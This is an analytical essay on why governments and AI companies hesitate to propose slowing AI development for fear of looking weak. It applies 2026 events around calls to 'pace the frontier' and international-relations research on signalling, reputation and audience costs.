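# Fear of appearing weak as a barrier to proposing limits on AI

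## What counts as proposing restraint, and who is watching

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow the rate at which their models improve. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. President Trump called the push a conspiracy that benefits China, according to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026).

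A government or company that would welcome slower AI development may never suggest it, partly because of replies like the president's. It expects rivals, voters, investors or its own side to take the suggestion as a sign of weakness. Nuclear arms control negotiators faced the same worry for decades, and much of the theory on the subject comes from arms control.

A restraint proposal here means an offer, public or private, to stop, slow or limit one's own AI development, alone or together with others. A demand that only the rival stop does not qualify, nor does a warning alone. In an article covered in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI could threaten the country's political security, but he did not offer to limit anything. Some statements are borderline. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees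 of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", which, as Fortune (2026) reported, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories left open when those tools should be used.

Proposals also differ in how much restraint they involve. A pause temporarily halts some development, while pacing only slows it. Amodei proposed pacing, and wrote that it does not mean an end to model training or technical progress. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the preference for pacing to a fatalism in the industry, which holds that someone will eventually invent a technology anyway, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the most one can do is slow development while safeguards catch up. Listeners sometimes confuse the two. According to Hsiao, European governments responded to the September calls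 by saying that halting AI was not an option, though Amodei had not asked for a halt.

### Proposing, accepting and keeping a limit

Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is a promise about his own company's conduct, and the other two are proposals that others would have to accept. Anthropic has committed on its own to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of continuing access as employees, so that they can check whether the company follows its safety practices and can report incidents. The second step is a set of common safety standards, with limits on the rate of progress, among AI companies in democratic countries. This would require the agreement of the other companies and, for some forms of coordination, government support. The third is an arrangement between democratic and authoritarian governments, which only those governments can make.

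Laboratories that propose a limit are also judged on whether they keep it. DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, an October 2026 column whose title asks whether a new model had saved face for Chinese AI after two silent months, mocked the American laboratories for calling for brakes while releasing one leading model after another. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had come out in September, and Gemini 4 Argon in October. The charge is only partly fair, since pacing as Amodei defined it allows new models. But a reader in Beijing who sees only the releases cannot tell a slowed schedule from an ordinary one. This is why most proposals emphasize verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are keeping to a limit.

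A government that proposes a limit on AI takes a risk that a government accepting one largely avoids. When a government proposes a limit unprompted, observers look for its reasons, and they will consider whether its programme is failing or it has lost its nerve. The government that accepts can explain that the other side asked. It also knows when it decides that it has a willing partner. The proposer does not know this, and if the other side refuses, it has revealed that it wants a limit without getting one.

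Simple algebra shows how proposing a limit differs from accepting one. Let B be what a mutual limit is worth to each side, p the proposer's estimate of the chance that the other side agrees, and c the harm that asking does to the proposer's image. Proposing is worthwhile only if p × B is greater than c. Accepting is worthwhile if B is greater than whatever harm accepting does, which is probably less than c, and p no longer matters because the offer has already been made. If p is one in ten, any c larger than a tenth of B is enough to prevent the proposal, even if both sides would gladly sign. This crude sketch leaves out cheating and treats c as fixed, though an offer that succeeds presumably harms the proposer's image less than one that fails. Still, it suggests that a fairly modest fear of looking weak can be enough to prevent an offer if the proposer also expects a refusal.

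### Three fears

The fear of "looking weak" covers at least three worries, about what the proposer can do, what it is willing to bear, and how well it judges other people.

A party appears to be behind when others conclude that it wants a limit because it cannot win without one. In the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers were suspected of being behind even though they had not proposed anything. ABC News reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, was ranked third in the world by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in July, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September. For about two months Chinese laboratories released little that drew notice, and according to DoNews people began to ask whether Chinese models were finished. Some linked the lull to new American defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of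 another. If a Chinese laboratory had proposed a general slowdown during those weeks, it would have had trouble persuading anyone that safety was the reason.

A party can also look irresolute, meaning that others think it could win but won't endure the harm that winning would involve. Resolve is the willingness to endure harm rather than give way, and a reputation for resolve is what others believe about that willingness, judging from past behaviour. In AI, the harms of carrying on include accidents, misuse and economic disruption, so a leader who offers to slow down because of them may appear irresolute. Trump presented strength as the alternative to rules in a post quoted in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026), writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On that view, a president who agrees to rules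 admits to lacking strength. The day before the post, Trump said he did not want to cede America's edge to China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

The third fear is of looking naive by trusting a rival who will cheat or who never intended to join. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, made this charge against a proposed American AI regulator. In an exchange reported by Fortune (2026), he argued that the regulator would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints. Critics of the July staff statement also called it naive about China, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Amodei seems to have anticipated the accusation. When Good Morning America (2026) asked him about a pause in June 2026, he said that the companies and countries involved should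 be willing to try. But he added that every relevant player, including adversaries, would have to agree, that the pause would have to be verifiable, and that he did not trust China. A speaker who worried only about looking behind would not have needed to mention distrusting China.

A measure that calms one fear may do nothing for another, or may make it worse. Strict inspection counters the charge of naivety, but it won't persuade an observer who thinks the proposer has lost its nerve. Releasing a powerful new model shows that a company is not behind, but makes the company somewhat less credible when it says that models are improving too fast.

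Much of the hostility in 2026 had little to do with weakness. The AI Daily Brief's list of complaints about the staff statement also includes virtue signalling and regulatory capture, meaning an attempt by established companies to get rules that suit them. Trump and his allies dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Chinese state media, in Hsiao's account, called the slowdown an American containment strategy. Someone who suspects containment thinks the proposer is strong and cunning. The term image cost is therefore best kept for losses an actor suffers because its offer makes it look weak, with distrust of its motives counted separately. A proposer who mistakes distrust for contempt might respond by sounding tougher, which would confirm the suspicion.

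### The audiences

A government's offer of restraint is addressed first to the rival state, which may accept it, ignore it, or press harder because it believes the other side is tiring. Allies may have their own plans for the technology, and they may wonder whether a protector that backs off in one contest will stand by them in the next. The domestic audience includes voters, political opponents, and a legislature that may have to turn the offer into law. Garekar describes the US Congress in September 2026 as divided and inactive on AI regulation.

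Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the penalty a leader faces at home for making a public commitment and then backing away from it. Image cost is broader because it requires no earlier promise and the audience may be foreign. A president who vowed to win the AI race and then proposed a pause could be punished both for abandoning the vow and for appearing weak. Without the vow, the president would risk only appearing weak.

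For companies, the most obvious audience is investors. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars when their chiefs called for a slowdown, and that AI stocks fell that week. Competitors are also watching, and may either match the restraint or take the company's customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped.

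Staff may be the audience most likely to reward an offer of restraint. The July signatories included senior executives as well as researchers. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming growth in AI capability to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required a coordinated slowdown. For a company whose researchers think this way, staying silent is also risky. Finally, regulators can act on what companies tell them. In the post dismissing guardrails, Trump also said that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". A company that tells such an official its technology is dangerous may invite limits that apply only to itself.

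All of these people hear the same public statement, but they want different things from it. They can't reliably tell from the words alone whether the proposer is confident or struggling, because either could say the same thing. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so it may prove little by itself. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came close to cheap talk in July when he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A costly signal, by contrast, is an act that reveals something about an actor because a different kind of actor would lose too much by copying it.

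Expense alone does not make an action a signal. Martin reports that Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share listing. Delay is expensive for a company with eager buyers, but a company that expected a poor reception might welcome the excuse, and an outsider would struggle to tell the two apart. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is a better signal, since a company with bad practices to hide has more to lose from inspection than one without. How much better depends on how much the evaluators are allowed to see and whether they are free to report it.

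### Who leads in December 2026

The meaning of an offer of restraint depends heavily on whether the leader or the follower makes it. At the end of 2026 American companies lead, and most estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind. The low figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures a model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), had 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before.

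Other estimates put China further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. In November, Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Ahmed (2026) gives up to nine in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The estimates differ partly because the April test came before both of Moonshot's recent models. The gap also depends on the task. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached on average step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Estimates based on public releases also leave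 out anything the laboratories have not released.

The American lead in computing power is much wider. Wang estimates that the US has roughly seven times China's capacity, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the figure at about nine. Parrack argues that computing power is the real American advantage, more so than a few months' lead in research, and that it gives the country room to pace the frontier.

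The race is closer among companies. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that on 23 October the Artificial Analysis ranking gave Claude Opus 5.5 58 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each. With margins this small, one release can reorder the ranking, and a company that proposes a slowdown while it is behind will look as if it wants time to catch up.

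Anthropic did not have that problem in September, since by Raschka's measure it had the top-scoring public model at the start of the month. If anything, its problem was that it had a lead to lose. Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If American developers took that year alone and Chinese developers kept to their present pace, a lead of three to nine months would be gone before the year ended, though Chinese progress might also slow if it depends partly on copying American models. An American offer to slow down therefore puts that lead at risk, and a rival cannot easily dismiss it as a plea from someone who is losing. But if both sides slow equally, the leader stays in front, which gives Beijing a reason to suspect the terms even if it has no doubts about American strength. A Chinese offer would raise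 the opposite suspicion in Washington, where officials would ask whether China wanted safety or just time to catch up.

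## What a rival learns from an offer to stop

An official in Washington who receives a Chinese offer to slow AI development has to infer why China made it. The official can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to work out how much the offer should change the estimated chance that China is weak. The result depends on how likely weakness seemed beforehand and on how often weak and strong proposers would each make such an offer.

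Suppose a rival gives a 30% chance that the proposer is weak. A weak proposer would make the offer 60% of the time and a strong one 20%. Of 100 possible proposers, 30 are weak, and 18 of those make the offer. The other 70 are strong, and 14 of those make it. So 18 of the 32 offers come from weak proposers, and a rival who has received one should raise its estimate of weakness from 30% to 56%:

P(weak | offer) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

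If strong proposers made such offers 50% of the time, 35 of the 70 would do so. The rival's estimate would then be 18 out of 53, or 34%, which is hardly worse than before the offer. The proposer is just as strong in both cases and may word its offer identically. The estimates differ only because the rival has a different belief about how often other strong actors would make such an offer.

If weak actors offer to stop more often than strong ones, an actor that makes no offer also looks slightly stronger. The table keeps the first two assumptions (a 30% prior chance that the actor is weak, and a 60% chance that a weak actor makes an offer) and varies only how often strong actors make offers.

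| How often strong actors make the offer | Estimate of weakness after an offer | Estimate of weakness after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 15% |
| 20% | 56% | 18% |
| 50% | 34% | 26% |
| 60% | 30% | 30% |

The damage an offer does to an actor's image is the gap between the last two columns. It is nearly 40 percentage points when strong actors seldom propose restraint, about eight when half of them do, and zero when they do so as often as weak actors. A strong government facing a gap of 40 points has good reason to keep quiet, but its silence helps keep such offers rare among the strong, which preserves the gap for the next government. The first strong actors to propose restraint suffer most of the damage, while most of the benefit goes to those who follow.

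The rates in the formula are the rival's beliefs, which may be wrong and can change quickly. The leaders of rival laboratories who backed Amodei's call in September gave observers some reason to think that strong companies propose restraint. President Trump's dismissal of the idea gave observers no similar reason to think that strong governments do.

The effect of an offer also depends on the rival's starting estimate. If the rival had initially seen only a 5% chance of weakness, the same offer (which a weak side would make 60% of the time and a strong side 20%) would raise that estimate to just 14%. Beijing already knows roughly how capable American AI is from public rankings and estimates of computing power, so an American offer should do little to change its view of those capabilities. There is no comparable ranking of resolve, so an offer could change Beijing's opinion of American resolve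 a good deal more.

### When a rival can exploit the inference

A rival's belief that a state is weak does most harm when the rival can act on it. In *The Costs of Conversation* (2019), Stanford political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro argues that states at war open talks only when they think they have shown enough strength and resilience that the enemy won't take their willingness to talk as weakness, and when they believe the enemy has limited capacity to escalate in response.

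*Talking to the Enemy* (Mastro and Siegel, 2023) reports that in over half the wars since 1945, at least one side refused to talk, publicly or privately, for the whole war. Eric Min found that in 93 interstate wars between 1816 and 2007, talks were under way on only 17% of the days of fighting, according to James Fearon's review of a book by Mastro in *Roundtable XII-6* (Goldstein, Fearon and colleagues, 2021).

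North Vietnam is the most detailed of Mastro's four cases. The United States made over 2,000 attempts to open talks during the first three years of its war there, and Hanoi ignored or rebuffed them all. Its leaders expected to negotiate eventually, but in 1966 they thought they had not yet shown they could withstand American bombing. The premier warned against any position "which the US might understand as a sign of weakness". They feared that agreeing to talk would persuade Washington that the bombing was working and that it should bomb more. American officials were in fact discussing how to combine military pressure with diplomacy.

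Hanoi changed its position in April 1968, a few months after the Tet Offensive, its large coordinated attack on the South. President Johnson had just announced a partial halt to the bombing, but there had been partial halts before, and this one fell well short of Hanoi's preconditions. Mastro and Siegel argue that Hanoi changed its position because North Vietnam had by then shown it could absorb escalation and go on fighting.

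In the 1962 border war, China was open to talks throughout because it had judged beforehand that India could do little to escalate. India stayed closed to talks even after China declared a ceasefire and returned captured territory and prisoners, because its leaders felt they had not yet proved themselves in the fighting. In the fourth case, the Korean War, China at first refused talks and later accepted them.

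Mastro and Siegel have also put the argument into a formal model. In the simpler version, a state decides whether to open talks, knowing that doing so will harm it at least slightly. The enemy then makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The enemy knows that only states that find the war hard to bear will have opened talks, so it offers just enough to satisfy the toughest of them. That state gains nothing from the bargain to make up for the harm of opening talks, so it does better to stay away. The enemy then lowers its offer to suit the next toughest, which drops out in turn, until no state is willing to open talks. The result is less extreme if the state opening talks has the bargaining power, but even then talks don't happen if opening them does enough harm.

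The fuller version replaces this fixed cost with the enemy's decision whether to escalate. The enemy escalates if the expected gain in its chance of victory outweighs the effort. That expected gain is the chance that the target is too weak to withstand escalation, multiplied by how much escalating against a weak target would help. Suppose it would add 20 percentage points to the chance of victory, and the enemy considers the effort worthwhile only for an expected gain of more than ten. In the earlier example, the enemy puts the chance of weakness at 30% before any offer, so it expects to gain six points and holds back. If strong states rarely make offers, an offer raises that estimate to 56% and the expected gain to about 11 points, so the enemy escalates. If strong states often make them, the estimate rises only to 34% and the expected gain to just under seven points, so the enemy still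 holds back and the offer is safe.

Mastro and Siegel find two situations in which even states with low resilience will open talks. In one, the enemy would lose more by escalating than it could gain. In the other, resilient states can clearly prove their resilience in a way that would hurt less resilient states too much to copy. A state that doesn't give this proof has already revealed its low resilience. The enemy will escalate whether or not that state talks, so it may as well talk.

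The reviewers in Goldstein and colleagues praised the book but questioned how widely its argument applies. Kristopher Ramsay of Princeton pointed out that becoming willing to talk suggests weakness only if states usually refuse. If every state were always willing, a rival would learn nothing from an offer to talk (the last row of the table above). Mastro largely agrees, and has proposed that the United States declare itself ready to talk from the first day of any war. She concedes that China might take even this standing policy as a sign that the United States is reluctant to bear the burden of defending its allies.

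Some governments refuse to talk for other reasons. Fearon noted that a government set on total victory, or convinced that the enemy would break any agreement, has little reason to talk even if it looks strong. Todd Hall of Oxford thought that Mastro had neglected the benefits of talking, which might sometimes outweigh the risk of appearing weak. She replied that she had looked for cases in which the expected settlement determined whether leaders would talk and had found none. Four cases from three Asian wars are too few to show how common the pattern is, but they do show leaders citing this fear in private, when they had no public audience.

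Mastro limits her argument to wars, because talks look most like surrender when the enemy is using force. An AI race has no equivalent of the bombing of Hanoi, so the fear should be weaker there. Her question about the rival's capacity to respond still applies. A rival that sensed weakness would presumably spend more and train larger models. China is short of computing power, so it could do much less of this after an American offer than the United States could after a Chinese one. On this reasoning, an offer of restraint is riskier for Beijing than for Washington.

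### The Tsar's proposal of 1898

One of the best-known offers of restraint came from a government that was struggling to keep up. On 24 August 1898, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited the great powers to a conference on disarmament (239 Days in America, *The Collapse of the Long Peace*, 2015). Russia wanted only to stop the growth of armaments, without disturbing existing levels or the balance of power, according to Hawkins's *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* (1986). In the invitation, reproduced in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*, Russia complained that rising financial burdens were "threatening the very roots of public prosperity".

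In peacetime Russia spent between a quarter and a third of its state budget on defence, the highest share among the great powers, according to *Financiers and Generals*, a study of Russian military spending. A history quoted by Econlib says that the finance minister, Count Witte, had practical reasons for pushing the Tsar and the foreign minister to sponsor the proposal. According to EBSCO's account, Witte saw a ten-year freeze as a way to bring the leading military states down to Russia's level.

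On 2 September 1898, The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that France had begun to distrust its alliance with Russia. Later that month the Russian government, disconcerted by the response to its disarmament proposal, stopped its newspapers from discussing the subject, according to a cable in the Evening Post's *The Tsar's Disarmament Scheme* (1898). When the conference met at The Hague in May 1899, many delegates came to suspect that Russia had proposed it out of fear, according to 239 Days in America. Britain and Germany were arming rapidly, and Russia could not afford to buy modern rapid-fire artillery for its army while also expanding in the Far East.

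The delegates' suspicion seems to have been right. They had other evidence besides the offer, including Russia's finances and the wording of the invitation, so we cannot tell from this episode how much they learned from the offer alone. The suspicion did not keep anyone away. EBSCO notes that a government that declined would have looked bad to liberals, pacifists and humanitarians.

The powers that came to the conference did not have to agree to anything. A government that believes its rival cannot keep up has less reason to sign a freeze, since it can expect to pull ahead by waiting. Any country that offers to limit AI while it is behind faces this problem, even if its rival never escalates. Leonid Istyagin writes that Russia met resistance at the conference, dropped its own disarmament plan and turned to agreements on the laws of war. It had already gained some political and propaganda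 benefit from the proposal. After its war with Japan, Russia opposed arms limits in principle.

### Do reputations for resolve exist?

Russia's rivals were mainly judging what it could afford. Governments also worry that a concession will make them look irresolute for years. Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) shaped American thinking on deterrence, argued that failing to answer Soviet probes in one part of the world would invite bolder ones elsewhere. In the strongest version of this view, if a country backs down over territory in Asia, others will doubt its promises in Europe.

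Two later books disputed this. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer drew on psychological research about how people explain behaviour to argue that leaders attribute an adversary's unwelcome acts to its character and its welcome acts to circumstances. A retreat is welcome, so they attribute it to circumstances and do not expect another. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined European politics in the 1930s and Soviet-American relations in the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers had predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. They looked at its current power and interests.

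If Mercer is right, a Chinese official would attribute an American offer to slow AI to something temporary, such as an accident or an approaching election. If Press is right, the official would largely ignore the offer and look instead at how many chips the United States has. Either way, the fear of a lasting reputation for weakness would be misplaced.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, answered that these critics had looked for reputation at the wrong time. Leaders use an opponent's record to judge its interests before a crisis begins, and they may never mention the record again. Before the invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, Argentina's foreign minister concluded that Britain would not fight for them because it had chosen to make deals over Suez and Rhodesia. A historian who read only the records of the crisis would find officials saying that Britain did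 not value the islands, but would not learn that they had inferred this from Britain's past conduct.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore examined which countries get challenged in the first place, using a dataset of 2,332 militarized incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and let the effect fade to nothing over ten years. They controlled for military capability, distance, alliances, type of government and how many disputes the country had recently been in.

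A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to be challenged as one that had not yielded in a decade. The increase was still about 60% when the state to which it had yielded was left out, so onlookers were drawing lessons too. A change of leader did not erase the effect. Military victory had the opposite effect, and a country without one in the past ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

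These are correlations, and a country that yields may already be in a bad period that would have attracted challengers anyway. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly address this by comparing each pair of countries with itself over time, and they still find the effect. A sceptic writing in War on the Rocks accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

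The data support some of that scepticism. A country that had yielded over territory the year before was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding over other matters had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, too small to distinguish confidently from chance. By analogy, an American concession on AI would probably affect later bargaining over AI more than it would affect a dispute over Taiwan.

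*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) examined how people judge a country's resolve. It used a conjoint experiment, in which people assess profiles whose features the researchers vary at random, so that the effect of each feature can be measured separately. Members of the American public relied heavily on a country's capabilities, its stakes, its signals and its past actions. A group of elite decision makers read costly signals in much the same way. So Schelling and Press each identified something that observers use. Both groups also judged democracies to be less resolved than autocracies. If Chinese officials think likewise, which the experiment did not test, they would see an American president as slightly less resolved even before any offer of restraint.

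### An offer is not a retreat

Most of this evidence concerns countries that gave way when challenged. A state that proposes a mutual limit has usually not been threatened over it, and it asks the rival to give up something too. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo excluded compromises from their measure of bad reputation because an observer could take a compromise as either a good or a bad sign. The doubling of risk they found is therefore weak evidence about a negotiated limit on AI, which would be a kind of compromise. It is more relevant to a government that stopped its own programme because a rival had threatened it.

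An unanswered offer lies somewhere in between, because the proposer has revealed its position and received nothing in return. Fearon, in Goldstein and colleagues, describes a related danger that economists call the ratchet effect. A party that accepts one demand shows that it can be pushed at least that far, and without a court to enforce the bargain, the other side may demand more. A government that offered to cut its AI training by a tenth might be asked to cut it by a fifth. If it was already afraid of looking weak, it could easily take the request as proof that the offer had been a mistake, even though bargainers ask for more in any case.

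### Goodwill and resolve

The rival wants to know whether the proposer can be trusted, as well as whether it is weak. Andrew Kydd's work on reassurance (2000, 2005) addresses the question of trust. Any state can say reassuring things, so a state that wants only security does better with a gesture that leaves it somewhat exposed, a type of "costly signal." The gesture must be risky enough to deter a state that only wants to lull its rival, but not so risky that an honest state would also refuse to make it.

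An offer to slow down can build trust and still damage a reputation for resolve, because a state that dreads the contest also has reason to make one. Suppose Beijing thinks the American government is equally likely to be honest or exploitative and, in either case, equally likely to be resolute or irresolute. An honest government would offer to slow down 80% of the time if irresolute and 40% if resolute. An exploitative one would do so 30% of the time if irresolute and 10% if resolute. After an offer, Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington is honest rises from 50% to 75%, and its estimate of the chance that Washington is irresolute rises from 50% to 69%.

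As in the first example, how weak the offer makes a government look depends largely on what strong governments usually do. If honest and resolute governments made the offer 80% of the time, as honest but irresolute ones do, Beijing would put the chance of honesty at 80% and the chance of irresolution at only 55%. The offer would then reassure Beijing more and suggest less weakness.

Attaching a larger sacrifice to the offer is a less certain remedy. It might deter governments that mean to exploit a deal, which would strengthen the case that the offer is honest. But it might also deter resolute governments that are willing to carry on without a deal, leaving desperate governments as the most likely to make the offer. A sacrifice that is harder for an irresolute government than for a resolute one, such as publicly preparing to resume development if the rival refuses, would help on both counts.

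Rivals also sometimes misread gestures that require sacrifice. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) studied nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States during the Cold War, including arms control talks and troop cuts, and concluded that American policymakers misjudged four of them. He argues that the Americans believed a gesture when Soviet leaders had risked their own political position to make it, for instance by going against the military. If he is right, domestic opposition can make a leader's offer more believable to a rival, though the rival may also wonder whether the leader can keep the promise.

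When two states disagree about what counts as cooperation, one may not know which of its actions the other will welcome. Haynes and Yoder model this uncertainty in *Offsetting Uncertainty* (2020) and find that it encourages honesty. A state that cannot tell what would please its rival has little to gain by pretending, so it may as well pursue its real goals, and the rival can learn those goals from what it does. Haynes and Yoder illustrate the argument with the split between China and the Soviet Union, and draw implications for relations between the United States and China today.

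American officials might regard an equal slowdown in AI as a generous offer, while Chinese officials might see it as a way to keep the United States ahead. If the Americans do not know which view the Chinese will take, they are less likely to be making the offer just to show goodwill. Chinese officials could then treat it as decent evidence that the United States wants slower AI development. They would still have to judge whether it wants this because the technology is dangerous or because it is tired of competing.

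## The domestic price of an offer

Voters, party colleagues and legislators also see a leader's offer of restraint, and unlike a foreign rival they can remove that leader. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) gives the best-known account of how they punish a retreat. It models a crisis as a war of attrition in which two leaders decide at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. The leader who backs down incurs a domestic "audience cost", which grows as the public confrontation continues.

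Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, point out that Fearon distinguished the audience cost from the loss of whatever the dispute was about, which is the same no matter when the leader concedes. If giving up a disputed island would lower a president's approval by ten points, and giving it up after threatening war would lower it by 25, the audience cost is the extra 15 points.

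Fearon thought that leaders could gain from risking this domestic penalty. A leader whose public would punish bluffing heavily will seldom bluff, so an opponent has reason to believe the threat. The threat may also commit the leader to fighting over something that was not worth a war beforehand, because backing down has become worse than fighting. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, which should give democracies an advantage. But if both sides commit themselves before either learns which is more determined, they can end up at war. Two governments that have each promised their public to win the AI race could get stuck in a similar way, both preferring a mutual limit but neither able to suggest it.

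### A first offer breaks no promise

A president who has made no vow about an AI race risks looking weak to the public by proposing a mutual limit, but faces no audience cost because there is no vow to break. Snyder and Borghard accept that a hawkish public may punish a leader for weak policies whether or not the leader made a threat. They cite Schelling's remark that a person who publicly turns down an invitation to play chicken has already played. A government that declines to race could be in the same position without having promised anything.

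American officials, however, have publicly committed themselves to staying ahead in AI. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). On 8 September, a few days before Amodei's essay, he said at an event held by the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins. President Trump ordered his agencies in early 2025 to plan for keeping America's global dominance in AI, as Garekar recounts, and after the September call he repeated that he wanted to keep the American lead.

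If Trump now proposed a slowdown, his opponents could quote these statements against him. Fearon's logic would apply, and each repetition of the promise would presumably make dropping it more politically damaging.

Research on audience costs still applies only loosely to a promise to win the AI race. Snyder and Borghard note that this research generally covers specific threats made during a crisis, not commitments made long before one. The promise also has no deadline and no agreed test of whether it has been kept. A president could argue that a verified limit on both countries keeps the promise because it keeps the United States in front. That argument would be much harder to make for a pause that only American developers observed. The promise therefore adds more to the political damage from a one-sided pause than from a mutual one.

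Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, but they may still face this problem. Some scholars argue that certain authoritarian governments face audience costs similar to those in democracies, according to the encyclopedia entry *Audience cost*. Snyder and Borghard mention that this could happen if the leader answers to a domestic elite, or if the government lets its public express hawkish opinions and then has to take them into account.

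### What the experiments measured

Audience costs are hard to measure from historical records because leaders who expect heavy punishment for a bluff avoid bluffing, so the heaviest punishments seldom happen. Offers to limit AI raise the same problem. A leader who is sure that the public would punish an offer does not make one, so nobody finds out whether the leader was right. Political scientists have tried to get around this problem by asking people to judge fictional presidents.

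Michael Tomz ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in 2007. His respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In some versions the president stayed out, and in others the president threatened to intervene but did nothing. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motive and power, along with the American interests at stake, so that no single feature of the story could explain the result. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that the empty threat lowered approval by 16 points, and that 72% of respondents explained their disapproval by saying that the president had said one thing and done another.

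The presidents in Tomz's experiment never went to war, so it could not show whether people object to leaders breaking their word in general or only to leaders backing down from threats. Levy and colleagues added presidents who promised to stay out and then sent troops. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly divided them into six groups of about 370. The main result comes from four of these groups.

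| What the president said | What the president did | Share who approved |
|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Stayed out | 29% |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Sent troops | 53% |

Breaking a threat lowered approval by 22 points compared with staying out all along, and breaking a promise to stay out lowered it by 12 points compared with going in as threatened. The other two groups read that the president had acted on new information, which removed most or all of the penalty. The participants were younger and better educated than the country as a whole, though Levy and colleagues found similar results within subgroups.

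A president who swears to win the AI race and then proposes to slow down most resembles the president with 29% approval, who promised force and did not use it. If the analogy holds, the vow makes a later offer considerably more politically damaging. The 12-point loss is relevant because a leader who promises restraint and later speeds up again has also broken a commitment, perhaps for the good reason that the rival cheated.

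For a leader who has made no vow, the first and last rows are more relevant. The president who never threatened anyone did about as well as the one who threatened and fought, and the two-point difference is well within the margin of error. So restraint did not by itself make the president unpopular. This is only modestly reassuring, since staying out of another country's war requires less of voters than limiting their own country's most valuable technology.

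*Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016) argues that the usual comparison mixes two punishments. People who rate a president badly after an empty threat may dislike the inconsistency, or they may dislike that the president threatened war at all, which Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost. To separate the two, an experiment needs a president who makes the threat and carries it out. This president has been consistent, so if approval is lower than for one who stayed out from the start, the loss must come from belligerence. Kertzer and Brutger conclude that the traditional experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the pattern varies considerably with the leader's constituency.

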